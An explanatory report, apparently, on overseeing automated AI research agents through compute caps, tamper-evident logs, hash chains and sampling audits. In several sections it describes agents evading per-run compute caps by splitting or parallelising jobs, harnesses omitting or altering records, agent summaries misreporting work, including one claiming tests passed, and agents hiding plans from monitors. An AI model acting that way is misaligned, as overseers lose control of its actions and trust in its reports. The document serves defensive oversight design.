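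The tenth run brings the lineage's total to 1,000 GPU-hours. The eleventh would bring it to 1,100, so the scheduler refuses that run, whichever agent or campaign submitted it, and sends the whole lineage to a reviewer.

The scheduler counts compute from the last checkpoint that people approved. If it included the original training of the laboratory's repair model, even a tiny experiment on that model might exceed the limit. The count should also include runs that generated training data. Otherwise, an agent could use 1,900 GPU-hours producing data and 100 training on it, and have only the 100 counted.

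Parallel runs are harder to catch. An agent can train 20 copies of a model on different data and then average them into one. If each copy has a lineage total of 100 GPU-hours, the total reaches 2,000 only when the agent tries to merge them. The scheduler can still block the merge, but by then the agent has used the compute.

An agent may split a job without meaning to deceive anyone, since engineers routinely break long training runs into pieces so that a crash doesn't destroy a week's work. But the agents in Anthropic's April project rationed their test submissions when a limit got in their way, and a laboratory should expect its agents to treat compute limits the same way.

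### What the agents themselves cost

An agent's reasoning also uses compute, because the agent runs a trained model every time it reads a file or decides what to do next. Running the model is called inference, and it usually happens on separate servers, so the cluster's scheduler doesn't track it. A laboratory can limit inference at the gateway, the service that passes requests to the model, by counting the text that goes in and out and refusing requests above a set amount.

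The two kinds of spending need separate limits because one is a poor predictor of the other. An agent can launch a 100 GPU-hour run with one short command, or spend thousands of dollars reading papers without launching anything. Kirgis and colleagues gave their agent a separate allowance for each.

By mid-August 2026, OpenAI's median researcher, ranked by agent use, was using more than $600 of inference a day, and the researcher at the 90th percentile was using more than $7,000. Over 250 working days, that is more than $150,000 and $1.75 million a year, respectively. OpenAI calculated the daily figures at the API prices outside customers pay, so they may overstate its own costs. They also exclude some usage, and "researcher" includes people who build infrastructure or manage projects.

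Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about AI, reads OpenAI's chart as showing that the median rose from about $50 a day in April to $150 in June and $600 in late August. He guesses that the jump happened because staff gained access to the model later released as GPT-6 Astra, but OpenAI does not explain it. A limit based on past spending would soon have been out of date. A cap of $1,500 a day, for example, would have been ten times the median in June but only two and a half times the median in August.

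A single cap for everyone is also awkward because the heaviest users spend far more than the median. A cap of $1,000 a day would not affect the typical researcher but would cut the heaviest tenth to at most a seventh of their current use. Some of those people may be running ten useful projects, and others may have left agents looping overnight. Reviewers can't tell these cases apart from total spending alone, so a sudden change in one person's spending is a better reason to investigate than a high total.

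A laboratory also has to decide what happens when an agent uses up its inference budget while its experiments are still running, because nothing would then be monitoring them for crashes or strange results. The gateway could reserve the last tenth of each budget for shutting experiments down, and the scheduler could pause any run whose agent has stopped responding.

Monitoring needs a compute budget that agents cannot use up. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed* reports that OpenAI's safety monitoring has a 20 per cent compute overhead. If monitoring drew on each agent's own allowance, the busiest agents would be the first to run without it.

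### What happened when OpenAI restricted one model

OpenAI's restrictions in the summer of 2026 are the best available evidence on how researchers use compute when a company limits one kind of work. OpenAI restored the training service it had shut down on 20 July, but with tighter restrictions. It also paused reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and reward, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Compute for reinforcement learning fell sharply while teams adapted.

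In the week after the August restrictions on Astra, the GPUs allocated to Astra-class work fell a further 59.2 per cent, and a 17.2 per cent rise for other models offset about 85 per cent of the fall. These percentages imply that Astra-class work had used about a quarter of the GPUs and that total allocation fell by only about 2 per cent. For every 100 GPUs that Astra-class work had before this fall, it lost 59 and other models gained about 50. Since those 50 GPUs were a 17.2 per cent rise, other models must have started with about 290.

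The data cover only reinforcement learning during one week at one company. The baseline is also unusual, since OpenAI notes that most of the Astra compute between 20 July and 6 August went to testing safety and security improvements. The end of those tests could explain part of the August fall, and the other models might have gained some GPUs anyway. OpenAI says only that the pattern is consistent with substitution, and adds that researchers described finding other uses for the compute.

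The Next Web treats the figures as a measure of what a safety restriction achieves inside a company that wanted it to work. That reading is too harsh if the restriction was meant to keep a possibly dangerous model in a secure environment, not to cut total research. But it is fair for a similar restriction proposed as a way to slow research down.

A cap on one kind of work can add to the reviewers' load. Suppose the invented laboratory caps its security research, which frees 10,000 GPU-hours a week. If 85 per cent of that goes to ordinary experiments that use ten GPU-hours each, the agents launch 850 more experiments a week. The managers should decide where the freed compute will go before imposing a cap, and lower the limit for all agents if they want less work overall.

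They also need to know what the compute was used for. Chan and colleagues recommend that companies track how much compute they use for each activity, and that governments develop ways to collect these figures confidentially, possibly as industry-wide totals.

### Proposals to cap automated research

Several groups want governments to limit how much compute companies put into automated research. *How to pace the US frontier*, published in August 2026 by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, suggests that companies use at least 70 per cent of their compute to serve outside customers and at least 25 per cent for safety research. That leaves about 5 per cent for capabilities research, which aims to make models more powerful.

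Such a rule depends on how people classify the work, and most research mixes safety with capabilities. The proposal partly addresses this by requiring companies to publish the code and results from the safety share, with limited exceptions. A company that used this share for capabilities research would pay for all the compute but share the benefits with its competitors. However, companies might also keep their best methods out of safety experiments to avoid publishing them, making those experiments less useful. The group therefore suggests starting with a safety share of about 5 per cent, low enough that little would be lost if all of it went to capabilities.

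The customer share has loopholes too. A company could have a customer generate training data and buy it back, or train on its customers' conversations. The AI Futures Project proposes banning both and giving auditors extensive access inside the companies.

An alternative in the same proposal limits which models may do the work. Companies could use a model for AI research only if it finished training at least nine months earlier. This would delay when AI systems become able to sabotage research or pass their own goals on to the next model. The rule would have little effect if automation does not speed up progress much, so people who doubt a large speedup have less reason to object. Auditors would still have to decide which activities count as AI research, and whether to exempt testing and monitoring.

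The group spent less than a week on these ideas and acknowledges their weaknesses. A fixed percentage provides most of its extra time while models are still fairly weak, when the group thinks extra time is less useful. The group would ideally limit risk itself, as judged by independent assessors, but concedes that this would be harder to run well and easier for a government to abuse.

A limit set as a fixed percentage of compute also allows more research as companies buy more computers. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, models a company whose compute doubles every six months and which normally uses half of it for capabilities research. After about 20 months of that growth, 5 per cent of the company's compute would equal the amount it originally used for capabilities research. Gan also finds that rules of this kind determine when each advance arrives, but that the danger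 still depends on how productive safety research is, which nobody has measured.

In *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?*, the newsletter writer felipecalerof prefers a yearly cap on each company's total research compute, with a tax that rises as the company approaches the cap. A cap on single training runs would miss most research, because final training runs use only about a tenth of research compute, according to one estimate for one company. The plan keeps a per-run cap only as a backstop, since a huge run is hard to disguise. A company could raise its yearly cap by getting approval for a safety case, a documented argument that it can manage the added risk.

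Companies could evade this plan, much as agents evade a cap on single runs, by splitting into several legal entities or labeling research as customer service. To detect this, felipecalerof suggests subtracting customer use from all the compute a company owns and comparing the remainder with the research compute it reports. This check would miss research that the company had counted as customer use.

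Fist and colleagues propose that the government act only after automated research crosses a threshold for severe risk. It would then encourage companies to move resources to safety work or to wider use of existing models. This addresses substitution because the rule specifies where the compute should go. But Fist and colleagues do not specify which activities should count, and the rule's effect would depend on that.

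ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* argues that each step up in capability takes several times more compute than the last, so a company that gives up a large share of its compute falls behind less than one might expect. A country worried about its rivals would therefore lose less ground by imposing a cap, but the cap would also slow progress less than its size suggests.

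### Compute as a measure of risk

All these limits assume that compute is related to danger. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) quotes the standard argument that development cost and compute correlate with capabilities and risks, are quantifiable, can be measured early and can be verified by outsiders. Carnegie Endowment (2025) would set rules for whole companies, starting when a developer's yearly spending on research or compute passes a set amount. Small firms would be exempt, and large firms could not avoid the rules by splitting a project into small runs.

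The correlation between compute and capability is weaker than it was. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) argues that nearly every major AI regulation assumes companies improve models mainly through ever larger pretraining runs, the first and broadest stage of training, and that recent events have undermined that belief. A fixed compute limit also permits more each year. CNAS (2024), a US think tank, estimated that the compute needed for a given level of language-model performance halves every eight to nine months. At that pace, a 100 GPU-hour run nine months from now would do what takes 200 GPU-hours today.

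Inside a laboratory, the amount of compute an experiment uses is a poor guide to its danger. The hypothetical proposal to train a small model on 2,000 working exploits needs eight GPU-hours, while a harmless check of an old model against a million routine test questions might need 3,000. Reviewers who started with the proposals that use the most compute would therefore read harmless ones before dangerous ones. Evidence that larger models tend to be more capable does not help reviewers compare the risks of two experiments on models of similar size.

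A cap is more useful for limiting what agents can do while nobody is watching. The invented laboratory's agents can use at most 4,200 GPU-hours between 6 p.m. and 8 a.m., with at most 1,000 for any one campaign. If an agent misreads its instructions at midnight, the reviewers know in the morning roughly how much work they may have to undo. But 4,200 GPU-hours is enough for 525 runs of the exploit experiment. The cap cannot prevent the first of those runs, so the launch software still has to refuse any dataset that the agenda does not list.

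## Logging experiments so that they can be checked later

When a bad experiment gets past the launch checks, someone has to work out afterwards what it did. That person may be an outside auditor, or a new employee investigating months after the laboratory replaced the agent's model. The log should let them reconstruct the experiment without asking anyone who took part.

### What the log must hold

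The invented laboratory divides the writing among several systems:

| Item | What it includes | Who writes it |
|---|---|---|
| Lineage | The agent, the responsible person, the declaration and the earlier experiments | The launch software |
| Inputs | A hash of every model, dataset and code file; software versions; random seeds | The launch software |
| Actions | Every command and tool call, with its full arguments and result | The sandbox |
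| Resources | GPU-hours, inference and network connections | The scheduler and the gateways |
| Outputs | Every file the run produced, with its hash | The storage system |
| Reasoning | The agent's notes and its final summary | The agent |
| Human decisions | Who decided what, when, and on which version of the declaration | The approval queue |

A log can mention every action and still omit the details needed to check them. *Auditable Agents* (2026) gives the example of a log that records an agent's call to a database but not the query or the data it returned. In the invented laboratory, such an entry would not show whether an agent had read ten known security holes or all of them. Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, finds a similar omission in a draft internet standard for agents, whose minimum audit fields include the requested action but not details such as the recipient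 of an email.

Software versions are easy to leave out of a log. *K-Dense BYOK* (Brueckner, Patel and colleagues, 2026) cites an attempt to rerun 10,388 published biomedical notebooks, which are documents that combine code with its results. Only 879 (8 per cent) reproduced the original result, and missing or unusable software libraries were the most common cause of failure.

Agents also make choices that a list of commands does not explain. When a model picks the next step, *AI-Driven Scientific Computing Workflows* (2026) recommends recording the model's version, the exact input it received, its settings, and the rule that turned its output into an action. The log also has to store the model's replies, because an investigator can't recover them by running the model again. *From Agent Loops to Deterministic Graphs* (2026) explains that replies vary with random sampling and with changes to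 outside services. *PROV-AGENT* (2025) links agents' prompts and replies to the rest of a scientific workflow, so that an investigator can trace one agent's mistake into the experiments that relied on it.

### Why the agent should not be the only author

Agents usually write their own records through the harness, the part of an agent that passes messages between the model and its tools. In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) examined 16 agent frameworks and found that the harness was the only writer of records in all of them.

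An agent's record can be incomplete without any intent to deceive. One widely used harness, SWE-agent, accepts one tool call at a time. When a model sent several in one reply, the harness rejected the reply and saved neither the reply nor the rejection. In one set of tests, this or a similar rejection left gaps in 19 of 28 records, and all 19 looked complete.

Careful reading does not reliably reveal tampering. Dai and colleagues altered one place in each of 115 records, then asked three AI models and a panel of people whether these and other, untouched records had been tampered with. The panel noticed 37 per cent of the alterations and wrongly suspected 10 per cent of the untouched records. One model noticed 85 per cent of the alterations but wrongly flagged 42 per cent of the untouched records.

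A second log, kept by a separate process outside the harness, worked much better. It recorded the harness's traffic with the model, the programs the harness started and the files it changed. Software then compared the two logs. An entry found only in the outside log pointed to an omission, and one found only in the harness's log pointed to an invention or a change. With rules fixed before the runs, the comparison caught 64 of 66 alterations and raised no false alarms on 84 unaltered records. In a harder test, the harness also reported to the model that a failed software test had passed, so the false result appeared in both logs' records of the conversation. The outside log had also recorded the test program's exit code, which exposed the false result in all 11 runs where a test had failed.

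The method was tested only on coding tasks of seven minutes or less. It can also miss false entries. Before the researchers changed one line of the check, an AI attacker that knew the rules could insert a false entry by repeating a genuine sentence from the record.

Brueckner and colleagues apply the same principle to a research assistant for scientists. Their application logs each of the agent's actions, while the agent keeps a separate notebook of hypotheses and conclusions. The application labels each link between a step and a file as observed, inferred or merely declared by the agent, so a later reader can judge how far to rely on it. But the log omits software versions, random seeds and all jobs on remote machines. It is also an ordinary file in the project folder, and the agent runs commands with the researcher's own permissions, so the agent could presumably edit it. A laboratory should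 keep its log on a system that agents cannot write to.

### How a hash chain works

An append-only log allows new entries but no changes to old ones. If someone gets around that restriction, a hash chain makes the change detectable. *NovaFabric* (2026) traces hash chains to Haber and Stornetta's work on time-stamping digital documents.

Each entry carries a code computed from its own contents and the previous entry's code. A toy version can use this rule: multiply the previous code by 7, add the number in the new entry, divide by 97 and keep the remainder. The invented laboratory's log for one training run might then look like this:

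| Entry | Contents | Calculation | Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Training used 38 GPU-hours | 7 × 0 + 38 = 38 | 38 |
| 2 | The model found 100 security holes | 7 × 38 + 100 = 366 | 75 |
| 3 | The model repaired 412 faults | 7 × 75 + 412 = 937 | 64 |

Suppose somebody changes 100 to 50 to hide the security finding. A checker who recomputes the code for entry 2 gets 25 instead of 75. If they replace that code too, entry 3 fails the check, because its code should now be 5. If they also replace the code for entry 3, the whole chain passes, and only someone who kept a copy of the original final code, 64, can tell that the log was changed.

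The laboratory should therefore regularly send its latest code to somebody it does not control, such as an auditor or a public time-stamping service. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) also notes that a tamper-evident log run by the operator alone still requires trust in the operator. The outside copy also reveals deletion of the last few entries, since the shorter chain would otherwise pass the check.

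Real systems replace the toy rule with a function such as SHA-256, which has about 10⁷⁷ possible codes, so in practice nobody can find a different entry with the same code. *aiAuthZ* (2026) describes a log that also numbers its entries, so a checker can tell a missing entry from an altered one.

If the codes match the outside copy, nobody has changed, removed or reordered the entries up to that point. The entries could still be false or incomplete, because an agent that wrote 50 in the first place, or never logged the security test, would also produce a valid chain. Dai and colleagues tested this by making a harness leave out the model's reply in 14 runs and invent a sentence in 14 others. All 28 records passed the check of the harness's own hash chain, but comparing them with the outside log revealed the error in every one.

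### Comparing the declaration with the record

Many research systems can keep good records, but *Autonomous Research Agents* finds that they leave agents to check those records against their claims, and agents rarely do so. In the invented laboratory, software makes the comparison after every run and checks network use continuously. The declaration for the repair experiment allowed two datasets, 200 GPU-hours and no internet. Three mismatches would have different consequences:

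| Mismatch | What the record shows | What it triggers |
|---|---|---|
| Different data | The sandbox logged that the run also opened a file of 2,000 working exploits | The system locks the trained model and blocks experiments that build on it until a reviewer has examined the case |
| More compute | The scheduler counted 260 GPU-hours, 60 of them charged to another campaign | The campaign pauses, and its owner either explains the charge and files an amendment or passes the case to a reviewer |
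| Undeclared network use | The network gateway logged an attempt to connect to an outside address | The system cuts the connection, stops the agent, suspends its credentials and calls the responsible person |

The network case is the most urgent, because the laboratory cannot retrieve data that has left its network. A model trained on the wrong data can stay in a locked store. Extra compute use may come from an honest mistake in labelling a job, and a delay of a few hours does little harm once the campaign has paused.

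The laboratory should compare limits like these instead of checking that the agent followed its plan step by step. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026), in *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, studied 5,851 real coding sessions. When agents stated a plan, they dropped 28 per cent of the planned steps on average, and straying from the plan did not predict whether a developer later had to change the agent's code. An alarm for every dropped step would mostly waste reviewers' time. *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?* (2026) uses a looser test that passes any run in which the planned steps occur in order, whatever else the agent does in between. This is too loose for risk review because a run could make an undeclared connection between planned steps and still pass.

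Checks need a separate result for claims that can't be settled because records are missing. Zhao sorts claims about agents into supported, contradicted and undecidable. For example, one logged unauthorized connection would contradict the claim that no experiment used the internet without permission last week. The agent's own log can never support that claim, because it would look the same if the agent had made such a connection and left it out. Support requires a record that would have shown the connection, such as a complete log from a gateway that no traffic can bypass. If the laboratory lost Tuesday's gateway log, the claim is undecidable unless another record contradicts it, and the loss is itself a fault. Zhao's argument assumes that the independent record is accurate, and the method has not yet been tested in practice.

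### What fieldworkers saw in a biology laboratory

A run can stay within all its declared limits and still use the wrong method. *The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh, published by the research institute Data & Society in July 2026) describes how scientists found such errors. It draws on fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory, where a team of biologists and computer scientists tests whether agents such as Claude Code and Codex can do routine analyses in ways that scientists would accept. The team runs the agents on repeatable tasks under fixed conditions, then examines the outputs and logs. Passi and Singh took notes on the team's meetings and conversations, and also spoke to people who build and use agents.

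In one task, an agent had to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a light on and off. It should have averaged each fly's speed and then averaged across flies. The results fell within the accepted range, and the team at first believed it had succeeded. When they reviewed its steps, they found that it had used one fly to represent the whole group, and that fly's average happened to be close to the group's. Comparing data, compute and network use would not have revealed the error. Passi and Singh conclude that auditing after the fact is necessary, but that records are often too long and scattered for people to interpret.

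Live monitoring adds time pressure to the same problem. To cope, the lead researcher watched a few signals that depend on the method. For example, a fly's left and right legs alternate when it walks, so a plot of the two front legs' movement should show opposite waves. If it doesn't, something has gone wrong. But the plot can miss smaller errors. Some programming languages count from zero and others from one, so an agent that moves data between them can shift every label by one video frame while the plot still looks plausible.

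Steering means setting an agent's instructions and limits before it starts. The team disagreed about how much of the method to put in the prompt. With detailed instructions, they might end up doing the scientific thinking for the agent, while sparse ones left it more room to make bad assumptions. In one small experiment, the agent did slightly worse with the sparse prompt, but the detailed prompt cost more to run.

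The fieldwork is good evidence of how agents' failures escape notice but not of how common they are, because it covers a single laboratory whose job is to look for such failures, and it doesn't count how often each kind occurred.

### Volume and summaries

Passi and Singh cite a test in which five agents exchanged 90 messages, totalling 7,230 words, to answer one question about the birthplaces of US presidents. Reading them at 240 words a minute takes half an hour, as long as an entire careful review in the invented laboratory. Logs of that length for 5,000 experiments a week would total 36 million words. Storage is a smaller problem. The outside log that Dai and colleagues kept was 2.78 times the size of the records it checked, and less duplication could have reduced this to 1.08 times.

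Automatic checks can also create more reading. On another set of 115 untouched records, the checks raised 37 false alarms with only the exceptions named in advance, and one after the researchers added exceptions for harmless differences. At those rates, the invented laboratory would get about 1,600 false alarms a week before the change and about 43 after it.

People who read the agents' own summaries instead of the logs will miss most of the work. In the sessions that Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich studied, a summary referred to about one action in eleven. Some shortening is inevitable, since the typical session had 59 actions and a summary that covered them all would be as long as the log. More worryingly, when an agent departed from the original plan, its summary drifted back towards that plan. Summaries are therefore least reliable about these departures, which reviewers most need to know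 about. One agent reported that all tests had passed when the log showed only text searches through the test files.

Checking summaries with another AI system may not help much. In one study, an AI judge found support in the log for 67 per cent of a sample of 99 claims that simple matching rules could not settle, while a person who read the same logs found support for 36 per cent. All the sessions in the study involved coding, and 83 per cent used one product, so the rates may differ for research agents.

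### Confidentiality and retention

A full log of a dangerous experiment may contain instructions for repeating it, along with passwords or personal data. The laboratory can put only hashes in the chain and store the contents separately, encrypted and accessible to a few named people. An auditor can then confirm that a file is the original without giving the whole audit team access to it.

This arrangement also allows deletion. In the system *aiAuthZ* describes, the operator erases old encrypted contents but keeps the entries, and the chain still passes its check because it was built from hashes. An auditor can later confirm that a decision was made and what it was, but can no longer examine the material behind it.

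The invented laboratory keeps an experiment's full log for as long as any model or dataset descended from the experiment is in use, which it can determine from the lineage. A fault may surface only in a model that agents train two years later, so a fixed period of one year, though simpler, could be too short.

Legal duties leave most of these logging questions open. Article 12 of the European Union's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to allow automatic recording of events, from December 2027 for some uses and August 2028 for others. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) notes that the article does not require cryptographic protection against tampering. Zhao adds that it doesn't specify which records would settle a particular claim, and that whether an agent counts as high-risk depends on its use.

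### How far to trust recorded reasoning

An agent's recorded reasoning, the text its model writes before acting, can reveal which idea the agent was pursuing and why it changed course, which is hard to infer from commands alone. But Passi and Singh warn that this text can be incomplete, wrong or deceptive in ways that are hard to detect. Also, only 670 of the 5,851 coding sessions contained any separate reasoning. It was typically 40 characters long, which suggests that the products had saved short summaries instead of the full text.

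AI developers are also cautious about the agent's reasoning, and the automated reviewers at OpenAI and Anthropic do not read it. Those reviewers decide whether to allow an action. An investigator who reads the log later can instead use the reasoning as a source of leads.

Reviewers should give more weight to notes that count against an agent than to notes in its favour. If an agent writes that it plans to get around a limit, a reviewer should investigate even if its actions look normal, because the agent has little reason to invent such a plan. A harmless explanation is weaker evidence, since both an honest agent and a deceptive one could write it. In the invented laboratory, if the agent noted that the exploit file might help, a reviewer would check the sandbox log to see whether the run opened the file. The laboratory should be careful about penalising agents for such notes, because the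 agents might learn to stop writing them while continuing to open the file.

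## Auditing a sample of the experiments

Complete logs let reviewers check any experiment later, but ten reviewers cannot check 5,000 experiments a week. In a sampling audit, they check a small number thoroughly and use the results to estimate how many of the rest have faults. They must first agree on what counts as a fault. The invented laboratory calls an experiment faulty if it used undeclared data or connections, skipped a required test, or reached a conclusion that its results do not support.

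### The chance of finding a fault

Suppose that a share p of all experiments is faulty and that auditors draw n experiments at random. Each draw has a chance of 1 − p of landing on a sound experiment, so the chance that all n are sound is 1 − p multiplied by itself n times. In every other case, the sample contains at least one faulty experiment:

chance of finding at least one fault = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

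To get the sample size for a wanted chance C, set the formula equal to C and solve for n, where ln is the natural logarithm:

n = ln(1 − C) ÷ ln(1 − p)

Auditors need to check 59 experiments to have a 95 per cent chance of finding a fault that affects 5 per cent of all experiments (ln 0.05 ÷ ln 0.95 = 58.4).

The formula does not include the total number of experiments. The same principle also applies in financial auditing. According to PCAOB's *AS 2315*, the sampling standard for auditors of US public companies, the number of items has virtually no effect on the sample size unless that number is very small. If the invented laboratory's agents double their output to 10,000 experiments a week, 59 audits are still enough. A small group needs fewer, because each sound experiment that auditors check and remove from the group raises the share of faulty ones among the rest. For a group of 100 experiments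 with five faulty ones, 45 audits give a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one.

The hypothetical laboratory audits 60 experiments a week. At 30 minutes each, the audits take 30 hours, or 15 per cent of the reviewers' time. They would take longer if the reviewers reran the code.

| Share of experiments with a fault | Faulty experiments a week | Chance that one week's 60 audits find one | Chance that 13 weeks of audits find one | Audits needed for a 95% chance |
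|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 250 | 95% | Nearly 100% | 59 |
| 1% | 50 | 45% | Nearly 100% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 5 | 6% | 54% | 2,995 |
| 0.02% | 1 | 1% | 14% | 14,978 |

Sampling finds common faults but misses rare ones. At 60 audits a week, the 2,995 audits in the third row take 50 weeks, and the agents would launch about 250 more faulty experiments in that time. This is tolerable if the fault is a mislabelled chart, but not if it is a model that has learned to attack software. An automated reviewer that screens every experiment is a better defence against rare faults, if it can recognise them. Random audits can then show which common faults the reviewer overlooks.

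### What a clean sample leaves open

*Attribute Sampling Plans*, a textbook chapter on quality control, cautions that faulty items may remain even when a sample contains none. If a fraction p of experiments is faulty, the chance that n audits all find no faults is (1 − p)ⁿ. This chance is 5 per cent when p is about 3/n, because ln(1 − p) is close to −p for small p and ln 0.05 is close to −3. After 60 clean audits, the true rate could therefore still be 5 per cent, or 250 faulty experiments a week. After 13 clean weeks, it could still be about 0.4 per cent, or 19 a week.

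The PCAOB uses almost the same numbers in an example. If an auditor can tolerate a 5 per cent rate of departures from a company's controls, a sample of 60 with no departures is good enough. A sample with two or more is not, even though two in 60 is only 3.3 per cent, because two would not be surprising even if the true rate were close to 10 per cent.

The formula also assumes that auditors recognise every fault in the experiments they examine. The PCAOB warns that they may not, which would make an audit ineffective even if it covered every item. If the invented laboratory's auditors recognise 60 per cent of faults, a true fault rate of 5 per cent will appear to be 3 per cent, and they will need 99 audits instead of 59. Even if 60 audits found no faults, the true rate could still be about 8 per cent. The laboratory can estimate what share of faults its auditors miss by planting known ones.

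Auditors also cannot sample an experiment that is missing from their list. A sample of recorded sales never includes an unrecorded sale, so a financial auditor who suspects missing sales starts from the shipping documents. The invented laboratory should likewise draw its sample from the scheduler's list of jobs, because the declarations omit any experiment that ran without one. Auditors should count an experiment with a missing log as faulty, because otherwise an agent would benefit from losing its records. Financial auditors ordinarily do the same when they cannot test a control.

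Faults often cluster, since one badly written agenda or one weak agent can spoil hundreds of experiments. Suppose that all 200 weekly experiments under one of the invented laboratory's 25 agendas are faulty, or 4 per cent of the total. Sixty experiments drawn at random from the whole list have a 91 per cent chance of including at least one of them. Auditors might save time by picking three agendas at random and reading 20 experiments from each, but they would then have only a 12 per cent chance of picking the bad agenda. If they did pick it, they would learn little more from 20 experiments with the same fault than from one.

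Even a properly drawn sample of 60 contains only two or three experiments from each agenda, so a clean result is no evidence that any particular agenda is sound. Weeks in which audits found no faults also stop counting as evidence once the agents switch to a new model. ISO's *Sampling procedures for inspection by attributes* (2026), the international standard for factory inspection, is meant for a series of batches from one producer using one process, and inspectors apply it separately to each producer and process. Because faults cluster, auditors who find one can check the other experiments by the same agent and under the same agenda, where they are most likely to find more.

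### Looking harder where the risk is higher

Some experiments should always be reviewed rather than sampled. The PCAOB asks auditors to examine every item for which they cannot justify the risk of a misleading sample, and to sample only from the rest. In the invented laboratory, this group is the 100 most demanding proposals each week, which people already review before launch.

The auditors can use stratified sampling, in which they divide the remaining 4,900 experiments into groups, or strata, and draw a separate random sample from each. Suppose that 4,000 are repeats with one setting changed, of which ten are faulty, and 900 combine methods in new ways, of which 27 are faulty. A simple random sample of 60 has a 37 per cent chance of including a faulty experiment. If the auditors instead take 40 from the new combinations and 20 from the repeats, the chance rises to 72 per cent.

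The auditors must then correct for the uneven sampling. Each audited combination represents 22.5 experiments and each audited repeat represents 200. If they find four faulty combinations and no faulty repeats, the raw rate is four in 60, or 6.7 per cent. The correct estimate is 4 × 22.5 = 90 faulty experiments out of 4,900, or 1.8 per cent. The 20 clean repeats are only weak evidence that the other repeats are sound, since more than 500 of the 4,000 could still be faulty.

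Risk-weighted sampling goes further and gives each experiment its own chance of selection, based on how risky it looks. That chance might rise if a reviewer approved the declaration unusually fast, if the agent has had a recent fault, or if nobody has audited the agenda for months. The auditors can correct for unequal chances as they do for strata, as long as they know each experiment's chance and none is zero.

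The laboratory should choose part of the sample at random, without using the risk scores, because the scores reflect what people already expect to go wrong. The repair model that learned to find security holes came from a cheap experiment with approved methods, so a risk score would have ranked it low. Wrong guesses about risk also make an audit less likely to find faults. If all 37 faults in the example were among the repeats, the sample that favours new combinations would have only a 17 per cent chance of finding one, less than half the chance of a simple random sample. Agents might also learn which features attract an audit and avoid them. The laboratory should therefore draw the random part after the experiments have finished, using numbers that no agent can predict.

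Choosing part of the sample at random also makes the results comparable over time. If auditors find twice as many faults after improving their risk scores, the agents may be getting worse, or the auditors may be better at picking faulty experiments. The fault rate in the random part can show which, provided the laboratory reports it separately.

### When to tighten and when to relax

Factories have used acceptance sampling for decades to decide whether to accept a delivery. An inspector checks n items from a batch and accepts the batch if no more than c are faulty. The choice of c balances two errors, rejecting a good batch and accepting a bad one. A common convention allows a 5 per cent chance of the first error and a 10 per cent chance of the second.

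The invented laboratory can treat each week's experiments as a batch and audit 60 of them. If the true fault rate is 1 per cent and the laboratory passes only weeks with no faults in the sample, it will reject 45 per cent of weeks. If it allows one fault, it will reject 12 per cent. But when the true rate is 5 per cent, the looser rule passes 19 per cent of weeks, compared with 5 per cent under the strict rule. A larger sample reduces both errors but can be expensive. In the textbook's example of a batch of 500, an inspector needs 51 items to tell a 5 per cent fault rate from 15 per cent, and 226 to tell it from 8 per cent.

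Auditors can save work by taking a second sample only when the first is unclear. In another of the textbook's examples, an inspector can check 134 items from a batch of 1,000 to distinguish a 1 per cent fault rate from 5 per cent. Alternatively, the inspector can start with 88, accept the batch if at most one is faulty, reject it if four or more are, and check another 88 if two or three are. The error rates are about the same, and the average number of items checked is always lower. This method is awkward when each check takes days, as food-safety tests do, but it suits experiments whose logs are already complete.

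Rules for changing the level of inspection are useful because managers under deadline pressure will otherwise find reasons to relax it. The ISO standard requires tighter checks when quality falls and allows lighter ones when quality stays good. According to SQC Online's *Switching Rules (ISO 2859-1)*, tightened inspection begins when two of five or fewer consecutive batches are rejected and ends after five accepted batches in a row. Inspection stops if five batches are rejected during tightened inspection. SQC Online's *Switching Rules (MIL-STD-105E, Z1.4)* shows that under the older US military rules, reduced inspection begins after ten accepted batches and ends after one rejection.

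*MIL-STD-1916*, another US military standard, requires the producer to deliver five good batches and correct the cause of the faults before tightened inspection can end. Correcting the cause matters for AI agents, because a fault that depends on an unusual input could easily disappear for five weeks. If the buyer has stopped accepting deliveries, sampling restarts at the tightened level.

The invented laboratory could adapt the rules like this:

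| Level | Audits a week | A week fails if auditors find | What changes the level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reduced | 30 | One fault | One failed week brings back normal audits |
| Normal | 60 | Two faults | Two failed weeks in any five bring tightened audits; ten good weeks in a row bring reduced audits |
| Tightened | 120 | Two faults | Five good weeks in a row and a corrected cause bring back normal audits; five failed weeks stop new launches |
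| Stopped | None | Not applicable | Launches restart at the tightened level once people have corrected the cause |

These rules count faults but ignore how serious they are. The PCAOB asks financial auditors to consider the cause as well, since discovering fraud calls for a wider investigation than discovering an error. The laboratory should also investigate more widely when an agent has disguised a banned plan, even if that is the only fault found that quarter.

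Factories can also check every remaining item in a rejected batch, a practice called rectification. The laboratory cannot do this for a whole week's experiments, but if the faults come from one agenda, it can read that agenda's 200 experiments in 100 hours. In the meantime, it can lock the agenda's outputs so that no later experiment builds on them.

The 2026 edition of the ISO standard adds skip-lot sampling, which relaxes inspection by letting inspectors skip some randomly chosen batches from a producer with a good record. Vandenbemden (2026), in *Third Revision of ISO 2859-1*, points out that the new rules also cover internal suppliers that pass work from one process to another. Agents hand results to each other in the same way. The DLA, which buys supplies for the US armed forces, accepts some products based on the contractor's own inspection results and verifies them with skip-lot checks,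 but only while it judges the contractor's inspection system to be reliable.

For research agents, auditing a small sample every week is safer than skipping whole weeks. Unlike a faulty batch of screws, which doesn't affect the next batch, a faulty experiment can produce a wrong result that later experiments build on. A good audit record also becomes outdated sooner, because a laboratory may replace its agents' model every few months while a factory may keep one process for years. The hypothetical laboratory should return to normal audits whenever it replaces the model.

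### Testing whether people understand the work

An experiment can pass an audit even if nobody in the laboratory understands it. In October 2026, Bodkin and colleagues proposed comprehension audits, which test people's understanding instead. Their proposal responds to signs that human attention is falling as AI-written work grows, such as fewer review comments per line of code. They also cite randomised experiments in which developers who learned a programming library with AI help understood it less well and, on average, did not save significant time.

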